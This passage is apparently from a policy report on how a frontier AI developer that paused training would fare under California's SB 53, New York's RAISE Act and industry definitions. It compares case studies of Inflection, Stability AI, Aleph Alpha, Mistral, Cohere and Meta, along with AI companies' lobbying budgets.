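SB 53 also has a revenue test. It defines a *large* frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and compute tests, and as of October 2025 only a few models were thought to exceed the compute threshold.

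A pause would suspend just one of the main duties:

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | After a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year | Large frontier developers | Continues |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from using its own models internally, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | Continues |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | All frontier developers | Continues |
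| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Continues |
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Applies only if the developer releases such a model |

Even the last duty might continue, because in the pause Irving describes, capability researchers move to product work, and some of their improvements to existing models could count as substantial modifications. Giving an unreleased model to a government institute for testing would not require a report, because the law does not treat access for evaluation as a release.

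A paused developer could lose its "large" status if its revenue fell far enough. It would then no longer have to publish a framework. It would still have to report incidents, but the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers. Anthropic's revenue, which Pejic reports as $17 billion a quarter, would have to fall by more than 99% for it to lose this status.

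California's legislators expected the definitions to go out of date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. According to the law, the legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and one aim of the review is for "frontier developer" to apply to companies that are "themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the legislature followed that aim literally, the fixed definition would become a relative one, and a paused developer would eventually fall outside it.

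However, the department can only recommend changes to the definition. An earlier version of the bill let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, among other changes made to meet opponents' concerns (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). A paused developer will therefore remain a frontier developer in California until legislators vote to change the definition.

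### New York, Illinois and proposals elsewhere

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as close to SB 53 in many respects.

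New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models that had taken more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the March amendment replaced a test based on compute with one based on revenue for deciding which developers count as large. This matters to a developer considering a pause, because its revenue can fall but it can't undo its past training. Unlike the first version, the amended law therefore gives a shrinking company a way out of the additional duties.

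Illinois is the third state to enact a frontier law, by the American Enterprise Institute's count in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), so California's choices about whom to cover may spread.

Michigan's House Bill 4668 would define the developers it covers by spending instead of compute, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. It would apply to a company that had spent $100 million or more over the previous year and had put at least $5 million into one model. If only spending on training counts, a developer that stopped training models would fall outside the definition within about a year.

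Congress has not enacted a definition of a frontier developer. The federal proposal that Anthropic published in 2026 would require independent testing of models above a compute threshold. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* does not specify that threshold. Testers would look for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A developer that paused would have no new models to submit, but the government could still act against the ones it had already released.

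### Relative definitions at summits and in industry bodies

For the 2023 Bletchley summit, the British government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 adopted nearly the same wording. A strict reading would exclude a developer as soon as a rival released a clearly better model, which has recently taken weeks.

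The definition described what the summits were about, but the hosts did not apply it strictly when deciding whom to invite. Most of the companies at both summits were not at the frontier.

The Frontier Model Forum has a more careful rule. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this nonprofit in 2023 to develop safety practices and share information about risks. At first it counted only models that exceeded the most advanced existing ones (*Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*). Its current definition, in *Our mission*, covers general-purpose models that outperform "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition broader than the current state of the art to include more companies that could contribute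 to its work.

The 12 months act as a grace period. Suppose a developer releases the best model in the world on 1 December 2026 and then stops, and a rival releases a better one seven weeks later, around 19 January 2027. Under the Forum's definition, the rival's model doesn't count as a point of comparison until it has been in wide use for a year, so the paused developer's model remains a frontier model until about 19 January 2028. In general, a model that was the best when it came out keeps its status for a year plus however long it led. If a better model was already out, the status ends once that model has been out for a year, which could be much sooner.

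The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a firm to show that it has the "expertise and resources to develop or deploy at scale frontier AI models". A paused developer could meet this test through its staff and computers, or by selling another company's frontier model, as Microsoft sold OpenAI's. A firm must also show that its safety reviews can lead it to delay or suspend a release, and a pause would be excellent evidence of that. These criteria are for joining, and it is unclear whether the Forum would remove a member that no longer met them.

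The Frontier Model Forum announced that Amazon and Meta had joined its four founders, and a June 2025 copy of its membership page lists all six companies. By August 2026, its home page listed only the founders. Amazon and Meta may have left, or the home page may be incomplete.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may set up a stricter standards body. In September 2026, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and to model it on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

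Li Jia reported on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn that the planned authority would support independent testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. It would also write the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment, so it would have its own definition of the frontier. Its founders did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, and had not settled the rules for membership.

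### A developer that stops in December 2026

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, releases it on 1 December 2026 and then stops. Suppose also that the model is the best in the world that day, that no rival has used more compute, and that the company keeps selling it and earns several billion dollars a year. Developers seldom publish their training compute, and a rival may well have used more already. If so, the developer would probably lose its place under the relative definitions sooner.

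Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four to five times a year. If *g* is that growth factor and *t* is the number of years since the pause, the largest training run will have used:

5 × 10^26 × *g*^*t* FLOP

If *g* is between 4 and 5, the largest model will have used 2 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2027, and 8 × 10^27 to 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP by December 2028. The paused developer's model will have used 20% to 25% as much compute as the largest one after one year, and 4% to 6% as much after two.

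| Definition | December 2027 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, more than 10^25 FLOP | Covered, at 50 times the threshold | Covered, at 50 times the threshold |
| 2023 US order, more than 10^26 FLOP (revoked) | Probably not covered even if the order had survived, because the company is no longer developing such models | The same |
| SB 53, frontier developer | Covered, at five times the threshold | Covered, at five times the threshold |
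| SB 53, large frontier developer | Covered, based on revenue in 2026 | Covered if revenue in 2027 was above $500 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Covered, with the additional duties of a large developer | Covered, with the additional duties if revenue remains high enough |
| Michigan's House Bill 4668 (proposed) | Probably not covered, after a year without training | Not covered |
| Bletchley and Seoul definitions | Outside, unless no rival has released a better model | Outside |
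| Frontier Model Forum's definition of a frontier model | Inside, but only for a few more weeks if a rival took the lead in January 2027 | Outside, unless no rival released a better model before December 2027 |

Growth in compute does not affect whether the paused developer meets most of the fixed thresholds, because its model will always have used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It would matter if California raised its threshold of 10^26 FLOP in proportion to the largest training run. If the increases started in December 2026, the threshold would overtake the developer's model after 12 months with fivefold annual growth in compute, or after about 14 months with fourfold growth. That is very close to the 13 or 14 months the developer would have under the Forum's definition, but this is mostly a coincidence of the numbers in the example.

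The legal label would also become less exclusive. If training gets cheaper and companies in second and third place keep increasing their compute, each year more of them will train a model with over 10^26 operations. By 2028 the paused developer could still be a "frontier developer" under California law, but so might a dozen companies that people wouldn't ordinarily call that. The list of companies the law covers would then be little help to an official who wanted to consult the leading developers.

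### Duties and roles

Hardly anything the developer keeps in this example gives it a say in policy. The laws require it to publish documents, report accidents and tell the truth, but none of them entitles it to a meeting before officials draft the next rule. For instance, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names four outside experts for California's review of its law in autumn 2026. Three were professors and the fourth was a former White House digital officer. None represented a frontier developer. According to California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, any interested person could comment on the department's review of the definitions until 1 June 2026.

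A member of the Frontier Model Forum has a representative on its board, helps decide what counts as good practice and exchanges information with the other members. The Forum does not lobby, but a company that lost its seat would lose a say in the practices that legislators may later copy. SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices", so the companies that agree on those practices will have some influence over what the law means.

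The planned standards authority would offer a more powerful role. According to Li, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. If that is right, the administration gave three frontier developers the first chance to set rules for their own industry, which is good evidence that having capable models gives a developer access to policymakers. A developer that planned to pause would have a strong reason to wait until the membership rules were settled, because after a year's pause it would have to ask companies that had overtaken it to let it stay. If it waited, it could argue as a founding member for a rule like SB 53's, under which having once trained a frontier model is enough to qualify.

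The division isn't complete, since a paused developer that kept selling its models in Europe could still help draw up the EU's codes of practice. Legal duties can also give a developer modest access to officials. A large developer in California normally has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal risks four times a year. Officials who read those summaries would get to know the company and might call it when they had a question. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as partly intended to produce evidence for later policies, and a paused developer would still contribute some of it.

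Perhaps the greatest benefit of remaining covered is credibility. Officials have reason to suspect a company that has stopped training and wants rules for companies that haven't. If the law still counts it as a large frontier developer, stricter reporting or security requirements would apply to it too. But it would risk much less by asking for a limit on new training runs, since it would not be planning any.

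### Whether compute is the right measure

Compute is a poor measure of capability, and it gets worse with time because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a newcomer could match the paused developer's model with less than 10^26 FLOP after about 19 months, or by the summer of 2028. SB 53 would then cover the developer that had stopped but not a competitor that had an equally capable model and was still improving it. California's legislators acknowledged a similar problem in the law, writing that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

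Lawmakers had practical reasons for defining frontier developers by compute. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer work out before training whether the law will apply. A developer can plan its compute in advance, but it has to train and test a model to learn how capable it is. Benchmark scores are also easier to dispute, and a company could deliberately lower a model's score to avoid regulation.

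Lawmakers have mostly addressed this weakness by adding other tests to the compute threshold. California and New York added a revenue test, which excludes small companies but doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. The EU lets officials designate a model regardless of its compute, and lets the Commission change the threshold. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed combining compute with computing costs, revenue, research spending and performance on evaluations. Its example cutoffs were about $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Under the spending test, whether a developer that paused still qualified would depend on how much it cut its budget. The American testing framework of June 2026 uses a model's hacking ability instead of compute.

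California may set some rules for all AI companies and others for only a few. The recommendations that Governor Newsom released in November 2026 include baseline standards for all AI companies, whether or not they are at the frontier. Those standards would cover a paused developer as long as it stayed in business. In December, however, Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill aimed at the five fastest-moving AI companies, as Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports. The bill would limit how much of their computing power these companies could use to have AI improve itself, and would require monthly safety reports verified by outsiders. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter.

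A developer that paused would presumably soon stop being one of the five. The bill would then restrain only its rivals, which is close to what a company would hope to achieve by pausing. But its support for the bill would be easier to dismiss, because it would be asking for limits that no longer applied to it.

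## What happened to companies that fell behind

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Inflection AI, Stability AI, Aleph Alpha, Mistral, Cohere and Meta among the participants in the Bletchley summit of November 2023. UKTN (2023) reported that Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, had said the only companies there would be those "building the most powerful models". Even then, none of the six had the best model. Since the summit, Inflection and Stability AI have lost their leaders, Aleph Alpha has given up competing on large models, and the other three have carried on without leading. Their histories are the closest thing to a test of how much policy influence a developer keeps after it leaves the frontier, although none of them stopped because it feared the technology.

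### Inflection and Stability AI

By early 2024 Inflection had raised $1.5 billion and had a reported valuation of $4 billion (Kopytoff, *Do shake-ups at 2 high-profile AI companies signal more to come?*, 2024). On 19 March Microsoft announced that it had hired two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the company's 70 employees. *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) reports that Microsoft would pay Inflection $650 million, mostly for a licence to its software. The remaining company turned to corporate customers.

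Until that week, Inflection had good access for a company of its size. Suleyman went in person when it signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and the company attended the Bletchley summit. Nine weeks after losing its team, it was still one of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* called the 16 "the most significant AI technology companies around the world" and included a statement from Reid Hoffman, another of Inflection's founders.

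Inflection probably signed because doing so was easy for both sides, though it may instead have kept its standing for a while after losing its team. The hosts wanted a longer list of companies than they had at Bletchley, and Inflection had already made similar promises in Washington. Carrying out the new promise was harder, since each company was supposed to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled after that deadline, lists Inflection among the companies that had not published one. Mistral had not published one either, and it has remained welcome in Paris, so officials do not seem to have held the omission against anyone.

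Inflection was one of the seven companies that made voluntary AI commitments at the White House in July 2023, but its access did not last. In September 2026, it was the only one of the seven with nobody at the White House lunch on AI.

On the Friday of the same week in March 2024, Emad Mostaque resigned as chief executive of Stability AI, the British company he founded, which is known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, describe a revolt by investors and an exodus of staff before he left. The company had been short of money for some time. For 2023 it had projected revenue of $11 million and costs of $153 million, according to *Instability at Stability AI*.

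Stability AI signed the second round of White House commitments in September 2023 and attended the Bletchley summit two months later. It did not sign the Seoul commitments, although its home government co-hosted that summit. The British government gave no reason. Stability AI may not have wanted to sign, and the commitments were about general-purpose models, while it mostly made image generators. It also had nobody at the White House lunch in September 2026.

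Both companies fit the prediction that a developer loses access within months of dropping out of the race, but they also fit most of the other predictions. Both were small, so an explanation based on size and money would also predict that governments would lose interest in them. So would an explanation based on expertise, because Inflection's experts had gone to Microsoft and many of Stability AI's had left as well. Only Inflection's place at Seoul favours one explanation over another, because the company can hardly have owed it to the knowledge of a team it no longer had.

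Neither company has an obvious policy achievement from before or after March 2024. They lost access, but there is little sign that they had much influence beforehand.

### Aleph Alpha, Mistral and the EU AI Act

Aleph Alpha had much more influence than Inflection, although its model was weaker and its customers fewer than its reputation suggested. Veterans of Apple and Deloitte founded it in Germany in 2019. It released its Luminous model in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, which made AI a priority for governments. German politicians then wanted a German AI company to support. In April 2023 an internal memo at the economy ministry (BMWK) recommended "making the BMWK visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much press coverage. Ludwig Ensthaler, one of Aleph Alpha's first investors, later said that all this attention "needed a target" and that Aleph Alpha became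 that target.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers and state secretaries from June to November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. In August, Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, joined the whole cabinet at its retreat in Meseberg. An entry from that month in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2023) lists the EU's AI Act among the subjects the company wanted to discuss with legislators and ministers.

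Neither Aleph Alpha's capability nor its size explains this. Its model Luminous was well behind GPT-4. *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024) reports that the company had around 60 employees in late 2023 and just under €1 million in sales that year, against a forecast of €5.9 million. That November, Habeck stood next to Andrulis to announce that the company had raised more than $500 million. Most of the money was a ten-year research grant from a German billionaire's foundation, and only €110 million was equity.

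Mistral rose even faster in France. A little over two months after its founding in April 2023, its representatives were discussing generative AI with Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior official for digital policy. The company had 22 employees during the AI Act negotiations. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister, and it was invited to dine with President Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée Palace. Another guest at the dinner was Stanislas Polu, whose company Dust builds software on other developers' models. Polu later wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state announce a policy based on it the next. If that is accurate, a startup with no leading model of its own had more immediate influence than most frontier developers can show.

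In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that the AI Act impose binding obligations on developers of general-purpose models. Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate how models are used rather than the models themselves, and the German government took up the argument. French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October, and in November the three governments proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct instead. The final deal in December dropped most of Parliament's proposed obligations. Most developers faced only transparency rules, with heavier duties for those whose models passed a compute threshold.

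Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the final law "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis credited a lot of work for the late improvements. But the executives' satisfaction doesn't prove that their companies shaped the law, and Corporate Europe Observatory exists to expose lobbying, so it is likely to find that lobbying worked. The heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had also travelled to Europe to press their case. France and Germany wanted AI industries of their own and might have resisted Parliament's rules even if neither startup had lobbied them.

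The three governments also didn't get everything they asked for, since the law puts binding duties on developers. In its assessment of the deal, Aleph Alpha called the requirements "demanding" and thought their effect would depend on how officials put them into practice. The startups probably strengthened their governments' resistance by giving ministers a local company to defend, but how much of the final text they changed is uncertain.

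Even so, this is better evidence of influence than an invitation to a summit, because Aleph Alpha made a specific argument, its government adopted it, and the law moved in the same direction within months.

The large American developers may have benefited from letting Mistral make the case. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who followed the negotiations, reported that many participants had noticed Microsoft, Google and others lobbying less towards the end. Microsoft then invested €15 million in Mistral in February 2024, and Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had acted as a front for it. Mistral was useful with or without a secret arrangement, because a developer well behind the frontier can sometimes be more persuasive than a leading one. A French minister could defend Mistral as a young company that Europe needed, an argument that would not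 have suited Microsoft.

### Aleph Alpha after it left the race

At the end of August 2024, less than nine months after the deal on the AI Act, Aleph Alpha announced that it would stop trying to outperform the models of companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Its main product would be software that helps companies and governments use AI models from any developer. Andrulis told Bergen that having a European language model "is not sufficient as a business model". By then, Mistral had raised more money and released a series of models, while Aleph Alpha had not notably updated Luminous.

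Aleph Alpha kept some of its government business after it changed strategy, including a deal announced in July for public employees in its home state of Baden-Württemberg to use its software to manage files and draft emails. The state still wanted Aleph Alpha as a German supplier, but it was willing to have part of the system run on a model from the French company Mistral.

Aleph Alpha's access to ministers is harder to trace. It did not sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024, but that was three months before it left the frontier, so its withdrawal cannot be the reason. Felix Duffy of the German campaign group LobbyControl had said, in a statement published by Corporate Europe Observatory, that the government "willingly opened its doors" to the company. That government's coalition collapsed in November 2024, and Scholz and Habeck were both out of office by the following May. Any company whose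 access depended on them would have lost it, whatever its models were like.

By September 2026, Aleph Alpha had agreed terms to combine with Cohere, a larger Canadian developer. BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026) reports that Cohere was in effect the buyer. The new company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The Schwarz Group, the retailer behind much of Aleph Alpha's funding, pledged €500 million. Aleph Alpha had given up on large models two years earlier, but Cohere still wanted it, partly because it was German.

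The lighter rules for smaller general-purpose models stayed in the AI Act even after Aleph Alpha stopped trying to build a leading model. A developer that wants to change a law needs standing while officials are writing it and legislators are voting on it. The changes it wins can remain even if it later loses some of that standing.

### Mistral and Cohere as national champions

Mistral never led, so there is no single date on which it fell behind. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* describes how it gradually changed from a direct competitor of OpenAI to a specialist in European digital sovereignty, and says it lost ground to American and Chinese companies because it was short of computing power and funding. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* says Mistral has clearly been left behind, even more so since Claude Mythos.

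Mistral's business has still grown, because European customers will pay for AI that keeps their data and systems out of reach of foreign governments. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion, which it called the largest equity fundraising ever by a European technology company, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d’euros pour étendre sa « couche d’IA souveraine »* (2026). The deal valued Mistral at €21 billion. A week later Numspot, a cloud company co-founded by a French public bank, said it would offer Mistral's models to public bodies and regulated industries. LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026) adds that the two companies already worked together for the Caisse des Dépôts, the state's investment arm.

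FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) reports that Macron has made Mistral a standard-bearer for French innovation at home and abroad. According to its headline, Mistral wants to matter in industry and not just in the president's speeches. This is an awkward position for a company, but Mistral is far from losing political access.

At the start of 2024, Inflection had raised considerably more money than Mistral, and neither had the best model in the world. Two and a half years later, Mistral was a national symbol in France, and American policymakers no longer seemed to notice Inflection. One reason is that Inflection lost its team and Mistral didn't. Another is that the American government still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whereas France had no company to replace Mistral.

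Cohere has never been a leading AI developer, but the Canadian government has strongly supported it. Cohere signed the White House commitments in September 2023, attended the Bletchley summit and signed the commitments at the Seoul summit. In the autumn of 2025, Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly, promised to make it "a Canadian champion". On 29 October 2026, the government committed up to C$1.6 billion to buying shares in the company, probably the largest federal equity investment ever in a private technology company, according to BetaKit's *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026). Cohere was trying to raise a total of C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, according to Dina's *‘Frontier fatalism’* (2026). If Canada spends the full amount, it will own roughly 4% of the company.

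The investment has critics. Some policy specialists doubt that the government should choose winners at all, or should bet so much on this one, and venture capitalists want to know what control it is getting in return. The published conditions answer part of that question. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere must:

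- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to more computing infrastructure there by the same year;
- keep its incorporation and headquarters in Canada;
- invest in research partnerships and create openings for students and recent graduates;
- continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The last condition is encouraging for a developer that wants to contribute to safety policy without leading the field. As part of a large commercial deal, Canada expects its safety institute to work with a company whose models are not the best available.

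The other conditions are less encouraging for a developer that wants to pause. Canada is paying Cohere to grow. According to the announcement, the money will let Cohere develop "far more advanced models", and the government will pay it in stages while checking on jobs and investment. Cohere could stop training new models and still use its computers to serve customers, but it would disappoint a government that had invested expecting it to keep training them. Canada would also become a part-owner of Cohere, and its financial interest in the company's growth would give it another reason to be wary of rules that would slow the company down.

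Cohere's views on risk make the partnership easier. At the Seoul summit, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed a growing focus on disinformation, data security and bias, and asked governments to concentrate on the risks "most likely to create problems". Most ministers could easily reconcile that with building a national champion. A developer that had paused because it feared a catastrophe would ask governments for something quite different.

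### Meta

Meta's models were close to the leading ones in early 2024 but fell behind in April 2025, when developers found Llama 4 disappointing and the company postponed the largest version. Its advertising business was unaffected, and Meta remained one of the largest companies in the world.

Meta's access to the White House hardly changed after the company fell behind. Mark Zuckerberg attended President Trump's dinner for technology executives five months after Meta released Llama 4, and the White House kept inviting Meta in 2026.

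Meta's most revealing invitation was to the planned signing of an order on frontier models in May 2026, because only five companies were invited. If the White House had chosen companies by model quality, Meta would have been the obvious one to leave out, as it had done in May 2023. By 2026 officials either used a looser standard or cared more about Meta's size.

Meta's experience best fits the prediction that a company keeps its access to policymakers for as long as it has money. It is also the case most similar to a pause by Anthropic or OpenAI, because Meta is a large American company that lost its place near the frontier but kept its revenue.

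But Meta reacted to its failure by spending more. In June 2025 it paid over $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI and hired that company's chief executive to run a new AI laboratory. By October 2026 one of its models led at least one of the tests in the Intelligence Index. Throughout its decline, officials had good reason to expect Meta to return to the frontier. They could also expect the $600 billion that Zuckerberg had promised to invest in the United States, which is the kind of spending a developer would cut if it stopped training. Meta's case shows that a very large company can keep its access while it is behind and trying to catch up, but it is weaker evidence about one that has announced it will not try.

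Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, but the code went ahead.

### The six cases compared

The two years can be counted from a specific date for Inflection, Stability AI and Aleph Alpha, but not for Mistral and Cohere. For those two, the table gives their position in autumn 2026, a little over two years after the Seoul summit. Meta's two-year period does not end until April 2027.

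| Company | Capability | Size | Home government's interest | Access about two years later | Account it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | A good chatbot, but never the best model; lost its team in March 2024 | Small: 70 staff, valued at $4 billion | Low, because the US had stronger developers | Little visible; absent from the White House lunch | None in particular, since it lost its models, money and experts together |
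| Stability AI | A well-known image generator, but no leading general-purpose model; lost its founder in March 2024 | Small: valued at $1 billion in 2022, with large losses | Some in 2023, when Britain invited it to Bletchley | Little visible; absent from Seoul and the White House lunch | None in particular, for the same reasons |
| Aleph Alpha | Well behind in 2023; gave up competing in August 2024 | Small: about 200 staff in 2024 | Very high in 2023, then uncertain after a change of government | About to become part of Cohere | Nationality |
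| Mistral | Never led; clearly behind by 2026 | Medium: valued at €21 billion | Very high | Presidential support and work for public bodies | Nationality |
| Cohere | Never led | Medium: valued at C$35.7 billion | Very high | Canada is buying a stake | Nationality |
| Meta | Near the front in 2024; slipped in April 2025 | Very large | High, because of its investment | Still invited after almost 18 months | Size and money |

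Companies kept their access if they were very large or if a government thought of them as its own. Under the capability account, governments would lose interest within months of rivals pulling ahead, so years of continued consultation would count against it. Governments have continued to consult Mistral and Cohere for years after they fell behind, and Meta for a year and a half.

Governments may still listen to the most capable developer, but compare only domestic ones. Mistral and Cohere are far from the best in the world, but each is the best in its own country, and BetaKit describes them as the only leading AI developers based outside the United States and China. This explanation could be tested if a second French developer built better models than Mistral's. If Macron then switched his support to that developer, it would show that capability had mattered all along.

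This version of the argument is worse for an American company than the original. Mistral can fall far behind OpenAI and still be the best developer in France. If Anthropic left the frontier, it would soon be behind two or three other American companies, and the US government could turn to them instead.

The cases count more against the idea that access depends on the lobbying budget. Mistral, with 22 employees, and Aleph Alpha, with around 60, reached heads of government in a year when Google, OpenAI and Microsoft were lobbying on the same law. Connections and nationality evidently helped them more than money could have. Both startups did use their access to weaken safety rules, as sceptics of lobbying would expect.

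These cases provide little evidence for or against the account based on expertise. Inflection lost its experts and its access, which fits that account, but it lost nearly everything else too, so its loss of access may have had other causes. None of the six companies gave up its models while keeping a strong team and a reputation for independent judgement, the combination that matters most for a developer planning to concentrate on safety research.

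The comparison also can't show how much access comes from having the best model, because none of the six had it to begin with. It does show what else can help a company keep its access to policymakers. The strongest evidence that leading matters still comes from Anthropic, which got a White House meeting because of Claude Mythos weeks after the president had told agencies to stop using the company's products.

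### Why a deliberate pause might go differently

Inflection and Stability AI probably lost more standing by failing than a healthy company would lose by pausing. Officials had little reason to consult a company whose staff had left or whose investors were in revolt. A frontier developer that paused in the way Irving proposes would still have its researchers and customers, and it could explain the pause as a judgement about risk. Officials might disagree with that judgement, but they would not think the company had been incompetent. In this respect, the two cases exaggerate how much influence a developer would lose by pausing.

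Governments supported Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha because they wanted more AI built at home. A company that stopped building it would be refusing to do the one thing those governments wanted, so these cases overstate how much influence a developer could expect to keep after a pause. Robert Habeck, then Germany's economy minister, would probably not have publicly backed a decision by Aleph Alpha not to train its next model. An American developer that paused also couldn't count on becoming a national champion, because many other American developers would still be at work.

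Mistral and Aleph Alpha's success also depended on what they asked for. They wanted fewer obligations for developers, and so did governments that hoped to build an industry. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists help politicians who already agree with them. A paused developer would want more obligations for its rivals, so it could repeat the startups' success only where officials already wanted stricter rules and needed help to write or defend them. The European Parliament might have been receptive in June 2023, but the French and German governments of that year would not have been.

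Meta's experience is therefore the best guide to how much access a company as large as Anthropic would keep after a pause, allowing for the investment that the pause would cancel. Anthropic would probably still receive invitations for about a year, perhaps longer if its revenue held up. The European startups are a better guide to how much influence it would have, and they changed a law only because the change suited their governments.

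## What lobbying money bought

Meta kept its White House invitations after its models fell behind, and no technology company spends more on lobbying in Washington. A developer that paused might also hope to buy the attention its models no longer attracted. Companies have to disclose much of their lobbying, and the laws they fought over between 2023 and 2026 are public, so it is possible to check roughly what the money achieved.

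### Federal lobbying budgets

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter. The table gives the totals in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.2 | 26.3 | 13.1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14.5 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
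| Anthropic | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The 2023 figures for the three largest spenders come from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles the filings. TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) gives the early totals for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) gives Meta's for 2024. Most of the 2025 figures, and the growth rates used to calculate several earlier ones, come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The 2026 column combines Issue One's second-quarter figures with first-quarter figures republished by Tech Oversight, another campaign group.

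Smaller developers spend far less. Cohere's federal lobbying cost $70,000 in 2023 and $230,000 in 2024, according to TechCrunch.

Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of $6.1 million, but the companies' own filings add up to only $4.4 million. POGO, a watchdog group, may be adding the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, so its figure is not comparable with totals from the companies' filings.

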